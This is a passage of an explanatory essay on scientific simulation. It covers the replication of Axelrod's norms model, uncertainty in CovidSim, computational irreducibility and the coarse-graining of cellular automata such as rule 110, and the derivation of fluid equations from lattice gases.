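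Because punishing lowers an agent's own payoff, agents tend to stop doing it, and the norm against defection collapses. Axelrod therefore added a metanorm: agents can also punish anyone who sees a defection and lets it pass. The norm became firmly established in all five runs of this version, each lasting 100 generations. Axelrod concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

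Galan and Izquierdo ran Axelrod's model 1,000 times, for a million generations each time. After 100 generations the norm was almost always in place, as Axelrod had found, but over the longer period it usually collapsed. The starting conditions did not affect the long-run outcome, because mutation can take the population from any state to any other.

The norm collapses because it deters defection so well. When agents are very timid, the few defections that occur are the ones least likely to be seen, so an agent who fails to punish them is unlikely to be caught either. Agents then gain nothing by being vengeful, and their vengefulness can drift down until defecting is advantageous again. Galan and Izquierdo therefore predicted that a greater temptation to defect would protect the norm by giving agents more occasions to punish. When they raised the reward for defecting from 3 to 10, the norm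 survived in almost all runs.

Details other than the number of generations also mattered. In one round, a defector can gain 3 points and lose up to 171, but an agent who never punishes can lose up to 3,078. When Galan and Izquierdo made punishing a non-punisher take a tenth as many points from both agents, which they considered more realistic, the norm collapsed quickly and did not recover. It also collapsed quickly when they chose parents by comparing random pairs of agents, although that method is equally consistent with Axelrod's general idea that agents imitate success.

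It is debatable whether behaviour over a million generations is relevant to a human society, whose rules would change long before then. Galan and Izquierdo answer that the model doesn't specify how long a generation lasts, so nobody can tell which part of a run corresponds to the short term. This lack of units is an equally good reason not to read much into the first 100 generations. The changes to the payoffs and to the choice of parents are better evidence against Axelrod's conclusion, because they made the collapse happen sooner. Galan and Izquierdo don't blame Axelrod, since nobody had enough computing power for their experiments in 1986. But short runs remained a problem. Roca and colleagues judged that some simulations in a later survey of spatial games should have run more than ten times as long.

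### The 940 parameters of CovidSim

All three cooperation models are small enough to describe on a page or two. CovidSim, which epidemiologists at Imperial College London adapted from a simulation of pandemic influenza, is far larger. It places simulated individuals in households, schools, universities and workplaces. In March 2020, its results helped persuade the British government to try to suppress COVID-19.

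In 2021 researchers in Amsterdam, London and Poznań published a study of how uncertainty in CovidSim's inputs affects its projections. They counted 940 parameters and, with advice from the Imperial team, chose 60 to vary in exploratory tests. They kept the 19 that affected the results most, then ran the program 3,000 times for each of two scenarios with different combinations of values for those 19. Three parameters accounted for about half of the variation in deaths in one scenario and two-thirds in the other: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the delay before sick people isolate, and the effectiveness of social distancing.

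The researchers measured uncertainty as the standard deviation divided by the mean. This ratio averaged about 0.20 for the inputs, but it was 0.61 for the projected deaths in one scenario and 0.39 in the other. The model therefore amplified the uncertainty about threefold in the first scenario and twofold in the second. The Imperial team's report had projected 8,700 deaths over 800 days for the first scenario, and the study found a small chance of five or six times as many.

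The figure of 19 out of 940 needs some care because many of the parameters, such as those for vaccination, played no part in the COVID-19 runs, and the study never varied most of the rest or the model's structure. Even with the uncertain inputs, the projections did not match the recorded deaths well, which suggests that the scenarios or the structure were also at fault. However, the Imperial team had not claimed to forecast deaths in the coming months. Their main message was that Britain would need several measures at once, and the study did not overturn it.

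The study also reproduced the report's original results exactly on one cloud computing service but failed to do so on a machine running Linux.

### Whether equations are safer

Equations can amplify uncertainty too. In the SIR model with a transmission rate β of 0.5 per day and a recovery rate γ of 0.2 per day, ten cases in a large country become about 81,000 after 30 days. If β is 10 per cent higher, they become about 363,000. This amplification is far greater than CovidSim's factor of three, although the comparison is a little unfair because it uses the period when the epidemic grows fastest. But the equation makes the reason clear. The number of cases grows as e^((β − γ)t), so the effect of a small error in β increases every day.

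Equations also rest on assumptions that are easy to overlook. The standard equation for how cooperation spreads is the replicator equation, in which x is the fraction of cooperators, and f_C and f_D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D)

With Nowak and May's payoffs, f_C is x and f_D is 1.85x. The difference f_C − f_D is then −0.85x, which is negative whenever x is above zero, so cooperators die out. This prediction is wrong for players who meet only their neighbours, because the equation assumes an infinite, evenly mixed population. A trained reader can at least see this assumption in the equation, since the payoffs depend only on x and not on where players live.

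Galan and Izquierdo found a similar problem in their own mathematics. They simplified the first version of Axelrod's model by assuming that all the agents are alike, and showed that an agent then always gains an advantage by becoming less vengeful, unless nobody is bold. This result can fail when agents differ. If 18 agents are timid, two are bold and nobody punishes, each bold agent earns 2 points per round, 3 from its own defection less 1 for the other's. If one of them starts punishing, its expected payoff falls to 1, but its rival's falls to −2.5, so the punisher earns more than everyone else. Galan and Izquierdo therefore checked every mathematical result by simulation.

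A computer can create artefacts from an equation as well. For example, a population might grow according to dx/dt = 3x(1 − x), where x is its size as a fraction of what the habitat can support and time is in years. The true solution rises smoothly from 0.1 towards 1, but a program that advances a whole year at a time gives 0.37, 1.07, 0.85, 1.24 and 0.36, and never settles down. Huberman and Glance made the same criticism of Nowak and May's grid, whose shifting patterns came partly from updating everyone at once. For the equation, shorter steps fix the problem, as they did for the measles town.

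Programmers can also mistype an equation. Checking the units would catch a missing N in the SIR infection term, but not a β of 5 where the modeller meant 0.5. Equations do seem safer in that they need fewer decisions that the theory doesn't cover. Nobody who writes down the replicator equation has to choose which individual goes first or who wins a tie. But *Evolutionary Game Theory using Agent-based Methods* (2014) points out that simulations can predict what will evolve in some cases that mathematics cannot handle, such as when mutation is strong and selection weak. It still regards mathematics as crucial for validating the simulations, and the history of these models supports using both.

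### Rebuilding, describing and assembling models

The most direct remedy is for someone else to rewrite the program from the published description. Axelrod (2003), in *Advancing the Art of Simulation in the Social Sciences*, urged modellers to replicate one another's simulations, two years before Galan and Izquierdo replicated the norms model. Such replication is still uncommon. Wilensky and Rand (2007), in *Making models match*, reported that, apart from a few classics, most agent-based models had never been replicated by anyone but their original developer. Janssen's reconstruction of Artificial Anasazi is another exception.

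Re-implementing a simulation tests it because the second programmer has to make the unreported decisions again, and may make them differently. If both programmers choose the same tie-breaking rule, their results will agree and the dependence on that rule will stay hidden. Agreement also doesn't show that the original authors interpreted the model correctly. Edmonds and Hales matched the published figures for three pairings almost perfectly, and discovered only through additional experiments that the donations were going to clones.

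Better descriptions of models would help reveal such errors. The ODD (overview, design concepts and details) protocol is a standard outline for describing agent-based models. The ecologist Volker Grimm and colleagues introduced it in 2006 and have revised it twice since. The overview gives the model's purpose, its entities and their variables, and the order in which things happen. The design concepts include what the agents can sense and where the model uses chance. The details specify the starting state, any outside data and each of the model's processes, ideally in enough depth for someone else to rebuild the model.

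An ODD description of Nowak and May's grid would have to specify whether the cells change together, so readers would at least know it was a choice. The protocol is less likely to have exposed how the tag model handled ties, because authors can't describe a decision they don't realise they have made. Publishing the program as well lets readers look the rule up, and Galan and Izquierdo put theirs online. Neither measure would have shown Axelrod that he needed to run the norms model for longer.

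The mathematician John Baez wants to change how people build these models. In *Agent-Based Models (Part 5)*, Baez (2024) complains that many agent-based models in epidemiology are single large programs, "opaque to everyone but their creators". With the computer scientist Nathaniel Osgood and others, he has developed ways to assemble epidemic models from smaller parts, using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. They began with diagrams in which boxes stand for groups of people and arrows for the flows between them. Each part can connect to others through a defined set of its boxes.

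One team might draw the SIR model, for example, while another draws a vaccination programme that moves susceptible people into an immune group at a rate v. To join the parts, the modellers declare that "susceptible" means the same group in both. The mathematics then determines the combined equation:

dS/dt = −βSI/N − vS

Each team can inspect and replace its own part without reading the rest of the program, and the diagram stays separate from the code that calculates the results. Baez and colleagues have been working to extend this approach to agent-based models, which is harder because the parts contain individuals and rules instead of a few flows. Explicit connections would make it easier to find the rule responsible for a step, replace it, and compare the results. They would not remove the difficulty that Lenhard and Winsberg describe in climate models, which arises only when the parts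 run together.

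## Simple rules whose results cannot be predicted without running them

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black or white, that all update at the same time to produce a new row. A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, so a table with eight entries is a complete rule, and there are 2⁸, or 256, such tables. The programmer has almost nothing to decide, because there are no ties to settle and no update order to choose. Yet for some of these tables, the only known way to find the millionth row is to calculate all the rows before it.

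### Rule 110 by hand

Wolfram gave each of the 256 rules a number. With 1 for black and 0 for white, rule 110 has this table:

| Left, own and right cell | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own cell's next colour | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rule's number comes from reading the bottom row, 01101110, as a binary number, which gives 64 + 32 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 110.

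Suppose the first row has a single black cell. That cell and its two neighbours read 010, so it stays black. For the cell to its left the three colours are 001, so it turns black. For the cell to its right they are 100, so it stays white, and every other cell has 000 and stays white too. Treating each new row in the same way gives:

```
step 0            1
step 1           11
step 2          111
step 3         1101
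step 4        11111
step 5       110001
step 6      1110011
step 7     11010111
step 8    111111101
```

Some facts about later rows follow directly from the table. The pattern grows by one cell on the left with each row, because 001 gives black, and never grows on the right, because 100 gives white. The cells in between are much harder to predict. A regular background forms on long rows, and small structures travel across it and change when they collide.

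The row of students in hats, which follows rule 90, is easier to predict. If only one student wears a hat at the start, the number of hats after t steps is 2ᵏ, where k is the number of 1s in t written in binary, so we can calculate it without working out the rows in between. For example, 1,000 is 1111101000 in binary, which has six 1s, so 64 students wear hats after 1,000 steps.

### Processes without a shortcut

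A process is computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find its later states than to carry out its steps. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram distinguishes this property from chaos. People may fail to predict a chaotic system because they don't know its starting conditions exactly, whereas they have to run an irreducible process step by step even if they know its rule and full starting state.

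Wolfram accepts that people can always build some kind of formula for a cellular automaton's later rows, but he counts the process as reducible only if the formula is simple and easy to evaluate. Small speedups don't count either. A 32-entry table of what two steps of rule 110 do to each group of five cells would halve the number of steps in every run, but the millionth row would still take half a million. Wolfram (1985) drew the contrast more sharply in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, where the work needed to find a cell's colour grows with the number of digits in the step number for simple rules and with the step number itself for irreducible ones.

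That paper also gives a reason to expect such processes. A computer is a physical system, and it cannot in general predict its own behavior faster than it runs. Suppose a shortcut could always reveal what any program would do, well before the program did it. Somebody could then write a program that applies the shortcut to itself and does the opposite of what the shortcut predicts. This is a contradiction, so no such shortcut exists. The same reasoning shows that no method, even with unlimited time, can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. Questions that no method can settle in every case are called undecidable.

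The cellular automaton rule 110 is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation given the right starting row. Some questions about its long-term behaviour are therefore undecidable. Matthew Cook published the proof of universality around 2000, as Coleman recounts in a student paper on cellular automata. Roughly, moving structures in the pattern carry the data, and their collisions process it.

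Some runs of rule 110 are easy to predict, even though the rule has been proved universal. An all-white row, for example, stays white forever, as the last entry in the table shows. Universality alone also doesn't determine how much time a shortcut might save over a limited number of steps, because that depends on how many extra steps rule 110 needs to run an ordinary program.

Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence is a conjecture that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations. If it is right, most complex behaviour in nature is irreducible, although Wolfram presents this as a strong suspicion and mentions a class of systems that look complex but turn out to be reducible. The universality of rule 110 supports the principle, because universality is surprising in a rule with only eight entries. But most rules that produce random-looking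 patterns have not been proved universal.

For small programs, it is possible to prove directly how fast a task can be done. Wolfram's *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* (January 2026) describes a search through every small Turing machine (a simple idealised computer) to find the fastest one for a given task. There are 4,096 such machines with two states and two symbols, and almost three million with three states. The number of steps the fastest machine takes is the absolute limit for machines of that size, though a larger machine might still be faster.

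### Wolfram's case for exploring programs

Wolfram concludes from irreducibility that scientists have been looking for the wrong kind of theory. The argument in *A New Kind of Science* has roughly these premises:

1. A theory in the traditional sense needs a shortcut, which yields a system's behaviour with much less work than the system itself goes through.
2. Most systems whose behaviour looks complex have no such shortcut.
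3. The rules behind complex behaviour are nevertheless often very simple, especially when people write them as programs.
4. Anyone can find out what a program does by running it, whereas an equation may only state a condition that the behaviour must satisfy, and may need elaborate analysis before it yields any behaviour at all.

Scientists who study complex systems should therefore explore programs and watch what they do, instead of seeking equations and solving them.

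Wolfram calls this work "ruliology" and defines it as "the pure basic science of what simple rules do". In *What Is Ruliology?* (2026), he says it begins a little like natural history, with people collecting strange specimens from among the possible programs. He recommends showing the results in explicit pictures, because a plot or a formal definition can hide unexpected features. He accepts that mathematics sometimes neatly summarizes what a rule does, but finds that the mathematics quickly becomes unmanageable even for very simple rules.

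The claim about running programs is true but limited. A run shows only what happens from one starting state, so the super-scientist Susan could check every step of a run and still be unable to answer a what-if question. People also run equations by calculating them in small steps, so the contrast between programs and equations is less sharp than Wolfram makes it.

The premise about shortcuts is more doubtful. It assumes that a theory gives a system's exact later states, but people often want less than that. One of Wolfram's own examples of ruliology is the finding that, when rule 73 starts from a single black cell, black cells appear only in blocks of odd length. This holds for every row of the pattern, so someone who has established it knows it about the billionth row without calculating that row. The 1985 paper allowed for such results in its last sentence, which accepts that people may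 still find questions with simpler answers.

### A simple description of a random-looking rule

The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), tested what happens when people ask for less detailed predictions. They noted that a physical model is usually correct only down to a certain level of detail, so its predictions below that level are of little use. They then tried to coarse-grain all 256 elementary cellular automaton rules, that is, to replace each one with a rule for larger blocks of cells.

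A coarse-graining needs a block size and a way of turning each block into a single coarse cell. It is valid only if running the original rule and then converting the final row into coarse cells gives exactly the same result as converting the starting row and then running the coarse rule. This must hold for every possible starting row.

Rule 146 is a good test because its patterns look random. Under this rule, a cell is black at the next step if it and its two neighbours now read 111, 100 or 001, where 1 means black, and white otherwise. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. One step of the coarse rule, which acts on these blocks, corresponds to three steps of rule 146.

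We can find the coarse rule by working out when the middle of three neighbouring blocks, which together contain nine cells, will be black three steps later. A computer can try all 512 possible colourings of the nine cells, but working backwards is quicker. If three adjacent cells are black, each turned black because of a 111, a 100 or a 001 in the row before. These triples overlap, so the last two cells of one are the first two of the next.

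- If the first triple was 001, the second began with 01. Neither 010 nor 011 gives black, so this is impossible.
- If the first was 100, the second began with 00 and must have been 001. The third then began with 01, which is impossible again.
- If the first was 111, the second began with 11 and must have been 111, and so must the third.

Three black cells in a row can therefore come only from five black cells in a row. By the same reasoning the five came from seven, and the seven from nine:

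```
step 0    111111111
step 1     1111111
step 2      11111
step 3       111
```

The middle block is black after three steps if and only if all three blocks were black at the start. So the table for the coarse rule has a 1 under 111 and a 0 everywhere else. This is rule 128, one of the simplest of the 256.

Blocks of two cells don't work with the same definition of a black block. Under rule 146, the six cells 100001 become 1001 and then 11, so the middle pair ends up black although none of the three starting pairs was black. Six white cells also contain no black pair, but their middle pair stays white. A coarse rule would therefore have to give two different results for the same three coarse cells.

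Rule 128 can be used to predict the coarse behavior of rule 146. If a stretch of exactly 15 black cells fills five blocks, three black blocks will remain after three steps, one after six and none after nine, whatever surrounds the stretch. Israeli and Goldenfeld also found that changing a few cells in a mixed block can alter the detailed pattern over a growing area, but the coarse description stays the same as long as the block is still mixed.

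But the predictions soon stop being informative. In a random row of a million cells, the longest black stretch is usually about 19 cells, and it loses one cell from each end at every step. After about ten steps no black block is left, and the coarse description stays white while the small-scale pattern continues to look random. Rule 128 explains how the large black areas disappear, but not the random-looking pattern that made rule 146 interesting.

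### Useful and trivial coarse-grainings

Altogether Israeli and Goldenfeld managed to coarse-grain 240 of the 256 rules. How much anyone learns from a coarse-graining varies enormously.

Rule 90 is one of the best cases. If we group the students in pairs and count a pair as wearing a hat when exactly one of its members does, the pairs follow the same rule as the students at every second step. If a single student wears a hat at the start, so does a single pair, so the picture drawn in pairs is the original picture at twice the size. This explains why the triangles contain smaller triangles, a pattern that is not apparent from reading the rule.

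Rule 184 is a crude model of traffic on a single lane. Each black cell is a car, which moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty and otherwise stays where it is. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the road into pairs of cells and recorded only how many cars each pair held. The coarse picture blurs the edges of jams slightly, but it still shows empty road, moving traffic and jams, which is probably what a traffic planner would need.

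For rule 110 they found a coarse-graining that anyone can check by hand. The rule table produces white, black, white (010) only when the cells above read 11100. The sequence 01010 contains two copies of 010 that share a white cell, and they would require the same cell in the row above to be both white and black, so rule 110 can never produce 01010. If the row is divided into blocks of five, and a block counts as black only when it reads 01010, every block is white from the first coarse step onward, as under rule 0.

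This prediction holds for the entire future of a system that can carry out any computation, but it is nearly worthless because it only excludes one short sequence. Israeli and Goldenfeld called it trivial. They got a better result from Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik's 14-colour universal automaton, whose design left some entries in its table open. When Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these in so that a cell keeps its colour, they obtained a coarse version with four colours in which nothing ever changes. It tracks three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out the complicated activity around them.

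In *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*, Weeks, Polack and Stepney proposed using mutual information to separate the informative coarse-grainings from the others. Mutual information measures how much people can learn about one thing by observing another. It is zero after the first step for the coarse version of rule 110 that turns white and stays white, because an observer who already knows that every block will be white learns nothing by looking.

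Francois, in *About Coarse Graining by elimination of relevant degrees of freedom*, complained that others had presented the physicists' work as a solution to unpredictability. The complaint is fair about rule 110. The work still refutes the idea that an irreducible system allows no general predictions, because even one uninteresting prediction is enough to refute it.

### The sixteen rules that resisted

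Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, or the versions of each that swap left and right, black and white, or both. They did not know whether they failed for some deep reason or only because they lacked computing power, but they suspected the latter.

They suspected this because rules for blocks of cells had proved much easier to coarse-grain than random rules. With pairs of cells, which have four possible states, they could coarse-grain about a third of the elementary rules into two colours. For randomly chosen four-colour rules, the success rate was about one in 16 million. The difference arises because the eight entries of the original rule determine the whole table for blocks, which has about two million entries when each block has seven cells. This makes the table highly regular, and Israeli and Goldenfeld conjectured that the regularities become easier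 to exploit as the blocks get larger. Experiments with artificially regular tables supported this, but they had no proof. Magiera and Dzwinel (2014), in *A Novel Algorithm for Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata*, later reported that the proportion of elementary rules with a coarse-grained version rises strongly with block size.

The number of possibilities rises much faster. There are 2 to the power 128 ways to classify all the blocks of seven cells as black or white, and checking one every millisecond would take about 10²⁸ years. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, avoided most of this work with a program that classifies one block at a time, deduces whatever follows and abandons a line of search at the first contradiction. On an ordinary laptop, they found every case up to blocks of seven in which one elementary rule coarse-grains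 to another, including 56 that the earlier map had missed. All 56 needed blocks of five or six, and blocks of seven added none.

The search still found no coarse version of the sixteen resistant rules. It also found none for four others that Israeli and Goldenfeld had coarse-grained, presumably with larger blocks. It covered only coarse rules with two colours, so it could not have found a version with more. Dzwinel and Magiera titled a 2015 paper *Irreducible elementary cellular automata found*, but Song and Grochow, who cite it, still listed the sixteen as an open question. Nobody had a method for proving that a rule cannot be coarse-grained at any block size.

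Magiera and Dzwinel use "irreducible" in that title for rules that have no coarse-grained version, whereas Wolfram's "computational irreducibility" concerns the work needed to find exact states. A rule can be irreducible in one sense but not the other. Rule 110 is universal and has several coarse-grainings. No one has found a coarse-graining of Rule 154, although it belongs to a class of rules that are fairly easy to predict because their patterns eventually repeat or nest inside one another.

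A proof that a simulation is irreducible would show that nobody can generally obtain the exact state at a late step without doing about as much computation as the simulation does. It would not settle whether people can understand the simulation, because they might still find a large-scale description that lets them answer their what-if questions, as they did for the traffic rule. They might also find only a trivial one, so they have to look in each case. Israeli and Goldenfeld add that the system determines which coarse descriptions are valid, and that people choose among those based on what interests them.

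### Equations without shortcuts

Irreducibility also gives no general reason to prefer programs to equations, because some equations are irreducible in the same sense. Rule 110 can itself take the form of an equation. Let a, b and c be the present colours of the left, own and right cells, written as 0 or 1. The cell's next colour is the remainder when

b + c + bc + abc

is divided by 2. For 111 this gives 4, which leaves 0, and for 011 it gives 3, which leaves 1, as in the table. In the same notation rule 90 is the remainder of a + c, and rule 128 is abc. These two have shortcuts. Under rule 90 the effects of separate black cells simply add up, and under rule 128 a cell is black after t steps only if every cell within t places of it was black at the start. Rule 110 has no general shortcut of this kind, although its equation is hardly longer than the others.

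The same is true of equations in physics. Wolfram noted in 1985 that people can design universal computers out of electric circuits, networks of chemical reactions, or hard spheres that bounce off one another and off fixed obstacles. Newton's laws of motion describe the spheres, and each symbol in those laws stands for something measurable, yet no general method can predict the long-term behaviour of every such arrangement. Wolfram also suggested that it may be undecidable whether a given solution of a differential equation ever reaches a certain range of values, or whether a system of several bodies is ultimately stable.

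These designs are very contrived, as the 1985 paper says, and they don't show that irreducible behaviour is common in nature. But they show that it can occur in systems that physicists understand very well on a large scale. A physicist can predict that halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature will roughly double its pressure, even though nobody can work out where one of its molecules will be a minute from now.

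## Deriving the equations of fluid flow from a set of rules

Air and water consist of very different molecules, yet engineers can test a slow-moving shape in either a wind tunnel or a water tunnel, as long as the Reynolds numbers match. In *Lattice Gas Hydrodynamics in Two and Three Dimensions* (1987), Frisch, d'Humières and colleagues explain that this works because the conservation laws and symmetries of the small-scale motion determine the form of the large-scale equations, while other details affect only the values of quantities such as viscosity. A computer could therefore replace the molecules with something much simpler. In 1986 Uriel Frisch, Brosl Hasslacher and Yves Pomeau did this with a lattice gas, a type of cellular automaton, and derived an equation for its large-scale flow from its rules.

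Breitwieser and colleagues checked their simulated epidemic against the SIR equations by comparing the curves each produced. With the lattice gas, people can derive the equations of fluid flow mathematically from the rules.

### Particles on a hexagonal grid

Each site on the grid has six nearest neighbours, spaced 60 degrees apart. Identical particles travel along the links between sites at one link per step. At most one particle can travel in each direction from each site, so six binary digits fully describe its state. At every step, the particles at each site collide, and then each moves to the next site in its new direction.

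The simplest version has two kinds of collision. In this table, 1 means that a particle is travelling in that direction:

| | E | NE | NW | W | SW | SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on pair, before | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| after, with probability ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| after, with probability ½ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Three-way collision, before | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| after | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

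In the head-on collision, two particles arrive from the west and the east, and both leave along one of the other two lines through the site, with their momenta still cancelling. The same rules apply if the picture is rotated by 60 degrees. Only five of the 64 possible arrangements at a site change, and in the rest the particles pass straight through. Every particle has the same mass and speed, so conserving their number also conserves their energy.

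### From particles to a fluid equation

The derivation follows averages instead of individual particles. Let N be the average number of particles, between 0 and 1, that travel in a given direction from a given site, taken over many runs with different random starting arrangements. Let c be an arrow one link long in that direction. The density ρ (particles per site) and the flow velocity u are then given by

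ρ = ΣN

ρu = ΣcN

where Σ adds up the six directions. Collisions change neither sum, so the density and momentum of a region change only when particles cross its boundary. If the averages vary gradually from site to site, this gives

∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρu) = 0

∂(ρu_x)/∂t = −∂Π_xx/∂x − ∂Π_xy/∂y

and a similar equation for u_y, with x pointing east and y north. Π_xx is Σc_x²N, the rate at which particles carry eastward momentum east. Π_xy is Σc_xc_yN, the rate at which they carry it north.

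These equations aren't yet a theory of fluids, because Π_xx and Π_xy depend on all six values of N. But collisions keep redistributing the particles among the directions, and after a few steps the six values depend only on what collisions can't change, the density and the momentum. In slow flow they are approximately

N = ρ/6 + (ρ/3)(c·u) + (2/3)ρg[(c·u)² − u²/2]

where c·u is the part of the flow velocity that lies along the direction c, and

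g = (3 − ρ)/(6 − ρ)

The first term divides the particles equally among the directions. The second puts more of them in directions closer to that of the flow, and the third is a small correction. For example, if there are 1.2 particles per site and the gas drifts east at a tenth of a link per step, about 24 per cent of sites have a particle going east and 16 per cent have one going west.

Wolf-Gladrow (2005), in *Lattice-Gas Cellular Automata and Lattice Boltzmann Models*, tested this on a grid of 320 by 320 sites, starting with the particles far from these proportions. After about ten steps, the proportions were close to the predicted values. In the direction with the most particles, the average over steps 30 to 60 was 0.3748, compared with 0.3759 from the formula.

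Putting the formula for N into the sums gives

Π_xx = p + ρg u_x²

Π_xy = ρg u_x u_y

with a pressure p = (ρ/2)(1 − gu²). In a real fluid without friction, the expressions for Π_xx and Π_xy are the same except that there is no g. Friction appears in the next approximation. Where the flow speed varies from place to place, the values of N lag slightly behind the formula, and this produces a viscous term. For slow flow at nearly constant density, the result is

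∂u/∂t + g(u·∇)u = −∇P + ν∇²u

Here P is a pressure divided by the density, and ν is the kinematic viscosity, the viscosity μ divided by the density. If we divide the Navier–Stokes equation by the density and leave out the outside force, we get the same equation without g.

Physicists developed this method of approximation, the Chapman–Enskog expansion, for real gases in the 1910s. When researchers use it to calculate the viscosity, they usually also assume that particles arriving at a site are statistically independent. In *Lattice Gases and Cellular Automata*, Boghosian considers this unlikely to be true, especially at high density. The derivation is therefore less strict than a mathematical proof, and researchers have to use simulations to confirm that the approximations are good enough.

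The derivation applies only to flow that is slow and changes gradually. The 2026 proofs that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can reach infinite speed do not apply to the lattice gas, because its particles never move faster than one link per step.

### Viscosity from counting collisions

Hénon (1987), in *Viscosity of a Lattice Gas*, calculated the viscosity by considering a gas that flows east, with the flow faster further north. Particles arriving from the north tend to bring more eastward momentum than those arriving from the south. As a result, each site receives too many particles on the line from north-west to south-east and too few on the line from south-west to north-east. Collisions reduce this imbalance while the particles' movement restores it, and the viscosity depends on where the two effects balance.

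If d is the chance that a direction is occupied, which is ρ/6, then

ν = 1/(12d(1 − d)³) − 1/8

in square links per step. With d = 0.2, (1 − d)³ is 0.512, the first term is 1/1.2288, or 0.814, and ν is 0.689.

The formula makes physical sense. In a thin gas, particles rarely meet, so the imbalance lasts longer and the viscosity is high. In a dense gas, colliding particles seldom have empty directions to leave in, which has the same effect. The viscosity is lowest, at 0.665, when a quarter of the directions are occupied. Three-way collisions do not affect the viscosity. They move particles from three alternate directions to the other three, and each set includes one direction from each line through the site, so the imbalance between the lines stays the same. Hénon reports good agreement with an earlier simulation.

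Other versions of the gas add a stationary particle at each site and more kinds of collision. With d still at 0.2, the formulas that Wolf-Gladrow lists for two of these versions give viscosities of 0.27 and 0.15, but the form of the fluid equation doesn't change. Rothman and Zaleski state more generally in *Lattice-gas models of phase separation* that, apart from certain pathological choices, the collision rules affect the coefficients of the equation but not its form.

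Hasslacher's *Discrete Fluids* (1987) points out that physicists can also derive the Navier–Stokes equations without particles, by applying conservation of mass and momentum to a smooth substance. That derivation doesn't determine the viscosity, so they have to measure it. The rules of the lattice gas determine its own viscosity, but not that of water.

### Converting steps to metres and seconds

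Anyone comparing the gas with water must first deal with the factor g. Tea swirls the same way in a cup on a smoothly moving train as it does at home, because the equations for a real fluid are the same for all observers moving at a steady velocity. This property is called Galilean invariance, and the lattice gas lacks it because the grid defines a state of rest. With d = 0.2, g is 0.375, so the flow carries its eddies along at only three-eighths of its own speed. For a gas of constant density, Boghosian's simplest remedy is to rescale the velocity and the pressure by g. If v = gu, the equation for v has no extra factor.

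The Reynolds number then connects the grid to the real world. Suppose water flows at 1 centimetre per second past a plate 1 centimetre wide. Water's kinematic viscosity is about 10⁻⁶ square metres per second, so the Reynolds number is

0.01 × 0.01/10⁻⁶ = 100

If d = 0.2 on the grid and the gas drifts at u = 0.2 links per step, then v = 0.075. For a Reynolds number of 100, the simulated plate must be about 920 links wide (100 × 0.689/0.075), so one link stands for about 0.011 millimetres. The water takes one second to travel the width of the plate, and the simulated flow takes about 12,300 steps (920/0.075), so one step stands for about 0.08 milliseconds.

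The same run also describes olive oil, which is about a hundred times as viscous as water, flowing past a plate ten times as wide at ten times the speed. Each link then represents a distance ten times as long. Because the fluid equations supply a dimensionless number, the units don't have to be guessed by fitting, as they would have to be for the forest-fire automaton, which has no such equation.

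However, a simulation with the same Reynolds number as a real flow can still differ from it in other properties, such as the speed of sound. Sound in the lattice gas travels at about 0.71 links per step, which in the water example is about 9 centimetres per second, compared with about 1,500 metres per second in real water. The simulation would be useless for studying sonar, but it can still describe the flow around the plate, because the speed of sound has little effect on flows much slower than sound.

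According to the formula for p, the pressure of a moving gas is also too low by a fraction gu², which is 1.5 per cent at a speed of 0.2 links per step and 6 per cent at 0.4. The derivation also leaves out terms that grow with the cube of the speed. Modellers can reduce these errors by slowing the gas down, but they then need a larger grid and many more steps to keep the same Reynolds number.

Early simulations produced recognisable fluid behaviour. Rothman and Zaleski show one from 1985 in which gas flows past a flat plate at a Reynolds number of about 70. Vortices form behind the plate in a pattern that qualitatively matches the results of experiments and other methods of calculation.

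### Why a square grid fails

In 1973, Jean Hardy, Olivier de Pazzis and Yves Pomeau proposed a similar gas on a square grid. Particles travel in four directions, and two that meet head-on leave at right angles to their original line. The gas conserves particle number and momentum at every site, but it doesn't obey the Navier–Stokes equations.

A real fluid flowing north-east carries eastward momentum northwards, but a gas on the square grid cannot. Each particle moves along only one axis, so either c_x or c_y is zero for every direction, and the sum for Π_xy is zero whatever the flow. Boghosian notes that the drag on an obstacle in such a gas would depend on how the obstacle is turned relative to the grid.

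A hexagonal grid has preferred directions too, so it might seem that it could only reduce this problem. In fact it removes it from the fluid equation completely. The terms in Π that depend on the square of the speed contain four factors of c, two from the definition of Π and two from (c·u)². To test whether a grid treats all directions alike at this level, pick any direction, take the cosine of its angle to each of the grid's arrows, and add up the fourth powers:

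| Chosen direction | Square grid | Hexagonal grid |
|---|---|---|
| Along a link | 2 | 2.25 |
| Midway between two links | 1 | 2.25 |

On the hexagonal grid, the sum is also 2.25 for every other direction. Boghosian explains that, in two dimensions, any quantity with four such factors that stays the same under a 60-degree rotation stays the same under every rotation. Staying the same under a 90-degree rotation does not guarantee this.

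Boghosian adds that Wolfram solved the problem at the same time as Frisch, Hasslacher and Pomeau. Wolfram's *Cellular automaton fluids 1* (1986) derives "slightly modified" Navier–Stokes equations for certain grids.

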